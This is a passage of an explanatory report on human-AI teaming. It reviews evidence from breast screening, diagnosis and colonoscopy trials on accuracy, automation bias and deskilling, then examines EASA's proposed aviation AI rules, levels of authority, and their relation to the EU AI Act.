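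The pace of the work also differs. A controller has seconds to judge a proposed turn and rarely learns how the traffic would have developed without it. A radiologist reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can usually look again or ask a colleague. In many screening programmes, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and doubtful cases may be settled at a conference. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. This is close to the monotonous monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long. Some clinicians have less time, such as endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera and have to notice a growth while it is in view.

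Later findings often show which reading was right. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a suspected cancer. An interval cancer, which causes symptoms between a negative screening and the next one, may reveal a miss. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, but according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, some of them grow quickly or do not show on a mammogram, so no reader could have found them.

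In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that laboratory analysers and monitors supply data for the doctor to interpret, whereas AI systems supply an interpretation. A doctor who doubts that interpretation can often order a blood test or another scan. These tests are a stronger check than the diagram in the Delft experiment, which drew on the same faulty positions as the advice.

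### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to examine.

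*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
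| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI support was acceptably safe by this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

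The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Each group had about 53,000 women. Screening found roughly 74 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. As Sánchez notes, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

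MASAI used an old version of its software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to almost the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0%). A hospital using version 2.1 could therefore expect to send more of the detectable cancers to two readers. The comparison gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers, and it did not involve radiologists working with the new scores.

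### Better than the person, but not better than both

MASAI had no group in which the software read the mammograms alone, so it shows that radiologists with AI support did better than two radiologists without it, but not whether they did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined both kinds of comparison in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They use "augmentation" for a combination that outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" for one that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

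The analysis used Hedges' g to compare experiments with different scoring. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. If a human-AI combination averages 80 points, its better member alone averages 83 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about −0.3. On average, the combinations clearly beat people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

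When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better on average than people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that found both patterns with the same design. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. If so, it becomes harder for people to judge when to rely on AI systems as those systems become better than they are at the task.

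Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital task.

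Trials with doctors show a similar gap. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer systems may help doctors more. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, though they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

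The division of labour may explain part of the contrast with MASAI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. MASAI did too, using software to select which mammograms needed a second reader. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour came closer to synergy or achieved more of it (p = .031). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors and warn that the link may not be causal.

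Another approach is to keep the doctors' and the AI's opinions independent until the end. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes, which would reduce this benefit.

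### A biased model and its explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

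The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw AI predictions for six more cases, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
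| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which allows for partial protection but rules out full protection. The explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but the clinicians did not make use of this information.

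The implications for language models, which can give their reasons in sentences, are less clear. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but in the 2026 update, people improved more with AI systems that explained themselves (p = .002). This result concerns average performance, so it does not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues' results show how the two can differ. With explanations, accuracy was slightly higher with the standard model but still far below the baseline with the biased one.

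Language models can mislead doctors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received suggestions from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The training did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

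An AI system can also mislead people when it gives no prompt. In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Explaining each prompt could not have helped with these cancers, because the AI gave no prompt for them. The lack of a conflict alert before the Überlingen collision was dangerous because it could mislead in the same way.

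Newer models give bad advice less often, at least on cases like those their developers tested. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.31. A correct diagnosis became an incorrect one in only 0.6% of assisted readings. But the model was right in 97.7% of cases, so the pathologists had few errors to catch, and the 0.6% figure does not show that they were good at catching them.

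Hospitals cannot assume that AI will be this accurate elsewhere. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays, summarised by Sánchez, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw alerts for one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall failure rate. Later findings may show whether the model or the clinician was right about a patient, but the hospital learns from them only if somebody compiles the results.

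### Detection rates on days without AI

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skill when a machine does their work. Colonoscopy is a good place to test this because it has an accepted measure of doctors' performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI software marks possible growths on the video, and in 20 randomised trials it raised the rate by an average of about eight percentage points.

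In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often endoscopists found adenomas without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before its introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

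The strongest rival explanation is workload. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

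The study's figures support some of this doubt. With the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% before the software was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If they had lost only the ability to work without the AI, they should have found adenomas more often with it than before. Something that affected every examination, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may therefore explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, so it is uncertain how much the missed growths mattered.

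Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that randomised trials that alternate between days with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit if regular use lowers performance on the days without it. Someone who looked only at the second period, for example, would think that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot growths may spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. That could be a good trade while the software works. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for better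 trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial that found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the earlier study.

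| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant rise was among the inexperienced endoscopists while they had the AI. After the researchers removed the software, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because some inexperienced endoscopists performed few examinations in the last phase, and others may have improved through practice alone. The endoscopists also estimated polyp size by eye.

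Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. This fits Osmani's idea of changed habits better than it fits a lasting loss of skill, but the loss would still matter to a patient examined on a day when the software was unavailable. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss.

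### When advice appears and who should see it

Doctors can consult an AI system before they form their own opinion, while they are thinking or afterwards. If the advice comes afterwards, there is a record of what the doctor thought first, so researchers can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on clinical data of this kind, including a study in Siena in which 21 medical professionals classified heart traces before they saw the AI's answer.

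The timing of AI advice seems to matter less than one might expect. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports substantial gains in accuracy both from advice given during a doctor's reasoning and from advice given after it. Doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, so asking them to commit to a diagnosis first does not fully protect them from being misled.

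What clinicians tell a conversational AI system can also influence its recommendations for better or worse, according to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). A doctor who mentions a mistaken suspicion may therefore see the system appear to confirm it. The instructions for one version of the system make it pause and ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment. If the clinician declines, it analyses the case independently and invites discussion afterwards. This keeps the two opinions separate until the discussion, much as ScreenTrustCAD did by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists.

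Personalisation in a hospital could mean deciding whether a particular clinician should see advice on a particular case. The expected effect of showing it depends on four quantities: how often the clinician is right alone (h), how often the AI is right (a), how often correct advice corrects a mistake (c), and how often wrong advice spoils a correct diagnosis (m). If the clinician's errors and the AI's are independent, then

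change in accuracy = (1 − h) × a × c − h × (1 − a) × m

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is right in 90% of cases, correct advice fixes 60% of mistakes and wrong advice spoils 40% of correct diagnoses. A junior doctor who is right 70% of the time gains about 13 percentage points. An expert who is right 97% of the time loses about two, because there are few mistakes to correct. The advice would be worth showing only to the junior doctor.

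Pedersen and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since only the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. They recommend giving the software to trainees and early-career doctors first. But inexperienced people may also be the easiest to mislead. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than real systems are, so the experiment is weak evidence of the size of the effect in practice. It does suggest that c and m can both be higher for a trainee, so a hospital that measures only c will overestimate the benefit.

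Finer personalisation would need good estimates for each clinician and each type of case, and hospitals would face the same shortage of data as MAHALO. Budzyń and colleagues had 1,443 unassisted examinations, but too few from each endoscopist to measure individual changes reliably. A rule based only on clinicians' experience is cruder but needs much less data.

### How the air traffic findings compare

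The hospital experiments confirm that acceptance is a poor measure of success, because a biased model's advice made clinicians less accurate. They also help answer whether people treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine, which MUFASA could not settle. In an experiment Sánchez describes, doctors given the same wrong advice did similarly badly whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general difficulty with judging advice.

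Explanations proved unreliable in both settings. Controllers worried about the time explanations take. But the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues did not have to monitor traffic and still missed the signs of bias, so giving people more time may not be enough.

The case for matching advice to an individual's style is weaker in diagnosis than in air traffic control. Two controllers can solve the same conflict differently and both be right, but when two radiologists disagree, a biopsy may show that one was wrong. Style could matter more in choosing a treatment, where competent doctors often disagree and no later test shows who was right.

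Hospitals can also divide the work more easily than air traffic control can. One woman's mammogram does not affect another's, so the MASAI trial could send some to one reader and others to two. Aircraft share the same airspace, so a controller and an assistant cannot divide them as cleanly.

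## The European aviation rules for human-AI teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants to regulate AI systems according to how they divide work with people. EASA drafts the EU's technical rules for civil aviation, including those for air traffic control equipment and controllers' licences. Its first proposed rules for AI, published in November 2025, set requirements for transparency and human-machine interaction. Personalisation is not one of their themes, but they would rule out some forms of it because they exclude systems that keep learning in service.

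### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide and do on their own. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels. A level 0 system gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision. A level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions. A level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and a level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

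EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2. This definition is based on the system's authority, so it avoids the disputed question of whether a machine can be a social partner. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, divides level 2 into two types. The paper is a discussion document in which the agency tries out guidance before writing rules. In "cooperation" (level 2A), the system helps people reach their own goals, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In "collaboration" (level 2B), the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can change the division of tasks as they work, so they need to communicate and share an understanding of the situation.

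Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that levels 1 and 3 also have two parts. The table unofficially assigns the levels to air traffic tools, most of them from the experiments and prototypes described earlier.

| Level | What the AI system does | Air traffic example | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background | A model that cleans up stored radar recordings | Showing its results to a working controller |
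| 1A | Helps a person take in information | A display that highlights two aircraft on course to pass too close | Proposing a turn |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | The adviser in the opening scene, which proposes a turn and waits | Carrying out the turn unless the controller objects |
| 2A | Decides and acts within a fixed division of tasks | The runway prototype, which changes the take-off sequence if the controller stays silent | Changing who does what during the work |
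| 2B | Works jointly with a person and shifts tasks between them | CODA in its Proactive-Strong mode, roughly | Running traffic that nobody is supervising continuously |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | A future version of Hawk that runs a quiet sector at night | Removing the override |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | The same agent without an override | Nothing, as this is the top level |

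An advisory system could move from level 1B to level 2A without any change to its algorithm. The MUFASA trial included arrangements at both levels. In one, the system carried out an advisory if it went unanswered, and only that arrangement counts as teaming under EASA's levels.

CODA is harder to classify because it changes mode during a shift. Its changing division of work resembles collaboration, but there is little shared understanding, since CODA cannot determine why a controller may be holding back an instruction. It would make sense to assess such an assistant at the highest level it can reach.

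The levels apply only to AI. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval and would have ranked high on a scale of authority. But it followed fixed rules, so it would have gone through ordinary certification even if EASA's proposal had been in force.

### What the proposal requires

The proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, covers only level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), systems built on expert knowledge, hybrids and generative AI.

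This leaves out many of the systems that researchers have tried with controllers. MAHALO's group model would be covered because it learned from controllers' solutions, but its optimiser, which another program tuned by trial and error, probably would not be. Hawk and Mallard rely on rules and manoeuvres that their developers collected from experts, so they would not be covered until a later extension.

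120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide on a website for drone pilots, summarises the proposal's main articles. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while in operation, and hybrid AI with a high impact on safety. For other systems, the developer rates each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimates how likely it is. Together, these determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6, which sets how much evidence the developer must provide. In the guide's example, automated taxiing might rate H3 and need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

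For a conflict-resolution adviser, the rating would depend heavily on what the developer assumes about the controller. A wrong turn recommended by the adviser could lead to a collision, and a rating based on that outcome would put the adviser outside the proposal. But the developer can argue for a lower rating because a controller normally checks the turn, a conflict alert may sound, and TCAS may still separate the aircraft. Boeing's rating of MCAS relied on a similar assumption about pilots, and the Delft experiment gives reason to doubt that controllers would reliably catch a wrong turn.

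EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also suggests that an AI tool used in an aviation organisation may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output without such a check. A controller who has a few seconds to look at a turn advised by an AI tool would hardly meet that standard.

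#### Explanation

The proposal requires "operational explainability", which means giving users the information they need about a system's output while they work. 120magl's guide interprets this for air traffic control as a clear explanation of why an assistant suggests a particular solution. EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A short statement of the target separation might therefore be enough during an urgent conflict, with a fuller explanation available after the shift. This fits what the experts in the ARTIMATION trial wanted.

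*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) shows how a developer might turn EASA's guidance into tests for AI agents that control traffic in a simulated replica of UK airspace. The software logs each simulation throughout, in enough detail to identify deviations, and people who need the logs can retrieve them easily. Controllers also have to see what an agent intends to do, so the simulator can turn the agent's plans into imitation flight strips. Human assessors then judge whether the plans are valid.

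These are good tests of whether an explanation is accurate and available, but they do not measure whether it helps a controller reject bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues' hospital experiment showed that an explanation can be accurate and available without helping people reject bad advice. A stronger test would include faulty advice in the simulation and count how often controllers caught it with and without the explanation.

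#### Tasks, override and speech

The same article of the proposal, DS.AI.170, covers human-centred design. According to 120magl, it calls for shared situation awareness between person and machine, dynamic task allocation, and ways to manage errors. The guide adds that controllers must be able to override an assistant's decision instantly.

Instant override is simple when an assistant only proposes turns. When it has been handling several flights, the controller also needs to know what it has already done, as with flight A's shortcut in the CODA example. EASA lists recovery alongside alerting and override, which suggests that a developer should have to show how a controller regains control of the flights, as well as how they override the assistant.

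The second issue of the concept paper covers speech in more detail than the summaries of the proposal do. It states that a system using spoken language should acknowledge what the user intends, deal with misunderstandings and avoid interfering with other communication. Avoiding interference is very important in a control room because an assistant that talked at the wrong moment could drown out a pilot's report, as an overlapping call did at Überlingen.

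#### Limits and monitoring

A developer must also define the conditions in which the system should work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this "operational design domain" also guides how training data is selected. If a model were trained only on pairs of aircraft at the same height, as in MAHALO, its domain could not include a conflict between a climbing aircraft and a level one. The controller would need to know when the traffic had moved outside the domain. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, worries that a system may stop responding at that point, or produce a made-up solution without any warning.

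After approval, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. In Halldale's article, EASA describes this as monitoring throughout the system's life. Such a rule might have exposed the failures of the sepsis model that US hospitals adopted. The choice of indicator matters because an air traffic organisation that tracked only how often controllers accepted the system's advice might record automation bias as success.

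### An adviser that differs for each user

EASA's framework has four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Published summaries of the proposal do not mention fitting advice to an individual's style. The concept paper comes closest, saying that users should be able to adjust the level of detail in explanations if the system offers that option. Personalising the display in this way is much easier to approve than personalising the advice.

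An AI adviser that learned from its controller during every shift could not be certified under the proposal. EASA told Halldale that learning must take place offline and that developers must introduce updates through a controlled and documented process. This addresses Endsley's concern that a system may change without its users noticing. It also means that a controller whose habits change would have to wait for an approved update before the system could adapt.

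A developer could instead train a separate model for each controller and freeze it before use, but this would take a lot of evidence. EASA expects training, validation and test data to represent the conditions of use and to be independent of one another. MAHALO had 36 solutions from each controller. If a developer kept 12 of them for testing, a model that is wrong one time in five would still predict all 12 correctly about 7% of the time (0.8 to the power of 12), so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the model had learned that person's style. A centre with 300 controllers would need 300 such tests, and more whenever somebody joined or the display changed.

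It would make sense to handle safety separately from a controller's personal style, because proposing an unsafe turn is dangerous, while predicting the style badly is annoying. One shared system could find the safe turns, and a small personal component could choose among them. The developer would then test the shared system thoroughly and show that the personal component cannot select a turn outside the safe set.

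Adjustable settings, which Westin and colleagues suggested after MAHALO, would be even simpler. If controllers could choose a target separation of 7 to 12 nautical miles in whole numbers, and whether to send an aircraft behind or in front, there would be 12 combinations. A developer could test all of them before release, and the centre would not need to model individual controllers. The system would still have to show whose settings are active, because a controller taking over a sector mid-shift could otherwise receive advice based on a colleague's preferences. The records should also include the settings, because investigators could not reproduce what the controller saw without them.

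Personal models also require personal data. The ECA insists that organisations should use pilots' operational data only with collective consent, and never to punish them or for manufacturers' commercial gain. Controllers could reasonably ask for the same protection, since records of how they solve conflicts also show their mistakes. EASA's published answers on data deal with quality, traceability and bias, but do not settle who owns the data or whether professionals should be paid for it, as the ECA wants.

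### From the AI Act to the control room

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and properly use its output, and to come with instructions describing its abilities and limits. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out that the oversight requirement directly affects how manufacturers design their products, including the interfaces through which users intervene.

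These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts rules for AI safety components in areas such as airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA presents the proposal as its response. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on controller licensing and air traffic services. The maker of a conflict-resolution adviser would therefore deal with EASA's specifications, and Articles 13 and 14 would apply only through aviation rules.

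The phrase "take into account" leaves some room for adaptation, which aviation needs. The Act's provision for stopping a system suits software that screens job applications, but a controller who stops an assistant in heavy traffic gets all its tasks back at once. An aviation rule can also require a gradual handover or a safe fallback.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how the agency has been aligning its earlier guidance with the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The guidance includes objectives on loss of skill and on adapting training to AI. EASA has moved over-reliance from the ethics part to human factors, where it fits better because the design of a display or a veto can affect how likely it is.

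#### What the postponement changes

In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The EU postponed the duties partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

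Aviation is grouped with the regulated products, so the relevant date is August 2028. But Articles 13 and 14 will not automatically apply to an air traffic adviser on that date, because their requirements take effect through aviation rules that the EU has yet to adopt. The postponement mainly gives EASA and the Commission more time. Existing aviation safety rules apply in the meantime.

#### Large language models

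The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan writes that it does. Its list of prohibited practices covers uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The Act regulates large language models as general-purpose AI, and a safety component built on one would have to meet the demanding high-risk requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, to be approved.

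Kirwan's conclusion is nevertheless close to the practical position in European aviation. The proposal does not yet cover generative AI, and Waller's slides give language models as an example of hybrid AI, which the proposal excludes where the safety impact is high. A developer therefore could not certify a language model to advise on conflicts under this framework. EASA plans to fill this gap in its draft, and doing so would not require a change to the Act.

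### Where the rules stand

EASA originally gave the public until 10 February 2026 to comment on the proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by 10 September. The second proposal, which will fit the general framework to the rules for air traffic control, flight operations and other areas, was also still to come, although EASA had planned it for 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) does not include the AI framework among the decisions the agency expected to take that year, and it lists a separate task on "smart cockpits" as on hold.

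The agency's exploratory work has moved faster than its rulemaking. On 3 June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge) and level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA is therefore discussing machines that work without a person present before it has finished its rules for machines that assist people. This order is defensible because a concept paper is not binding and gives developers early warning, but it may also encourage the fear that teaming is only a step towards removing people.

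Mitchell says EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or level 3A system before 2035, or a level 3B system before 2050. Approval depends on rules and evidence as well as on what the technology can do. A cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty was one of ten finalists in an aviation AI competition at EASA's conference in Cologne in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would put the assistant at level 1.

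EASA's September paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities offers questions for regulators to ask and does not recommend copying the European model. Some of the questions are hard to answer for the prototypes described earlier. One is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, which is already hard to answer for CODA's Proactive-Strong mode.

### Objections from pilots, controllers and industry

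The ECA objects to the principle behind level 2. In Halldale's article, it says that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority. EASA replies that its framework keeps human oversight, initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and excludes learning in service. These limits reduce the danger, but the disagreement remains because a level 2 system by definition makes some decisions automatically. The ECA's position would be easier to apply if the ECA specified which decisions must stay with humans, since pilots already let TCAS decide whether to climb or descend.

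The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA takes a more modest position, requiring explanations that suit the user and the context, together with evidence from testing. It does not expect a pilot or controller to follow every calculation in a neural network. EASA's approach seems more workable, provided the testing is thorough. Both agree that AI should not lower safety standards.

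Controllers raised their main objection before the proposal appeared. A group from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) met more than 36 times to write guidance on new technology. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) criticises the expectation that controllers will move from controlling traffic to monitoring machines. Citing Bainbridge, it argues that the human contribution becomes more crucial as systems become more advanced, and it calls for "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology". The group wants designers and controllers to develop tools together, starting with the reason for the project and the skills it affects, then analysing how controllers think through the task, and only then testing the tool.

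EASA's insistence on a workable human role partly addresses this. Its levels do not, because they measure how much the machine does and not whether the person's remaining job is a good one. Two level 2A assistants could affect controllers very differently. One might handle transponder codes while the controller still separates aircraft, and the other might separate the aircraft while the controller watches. A regulator who looked only at the level would treat them alike, and would need the risk assessment and human factors tests to find the difference.

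Professionals outside these organisations have doubts too. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey rejected at least one of the AI scenarios it described. They worried about privacy, liability, security and the limits of AI performance. Respondents who rejected one scenario may have welcomed others, so the figure shows selective caution more than general opposition.

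Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes industry concerns that compliance could slow development and put European companies at a disadvantage. EASA's answer is proportionality, with less evidence required for low-risk systems and more for critical ones. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". This helps makers of maintenance tools or flow-planning aids more than makers of conflict-resolution advisers, because the benefits and risks of those advisers both come from working close to the decisions that keep aircraft apart.

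## The United States' SMART system for planning air traffic

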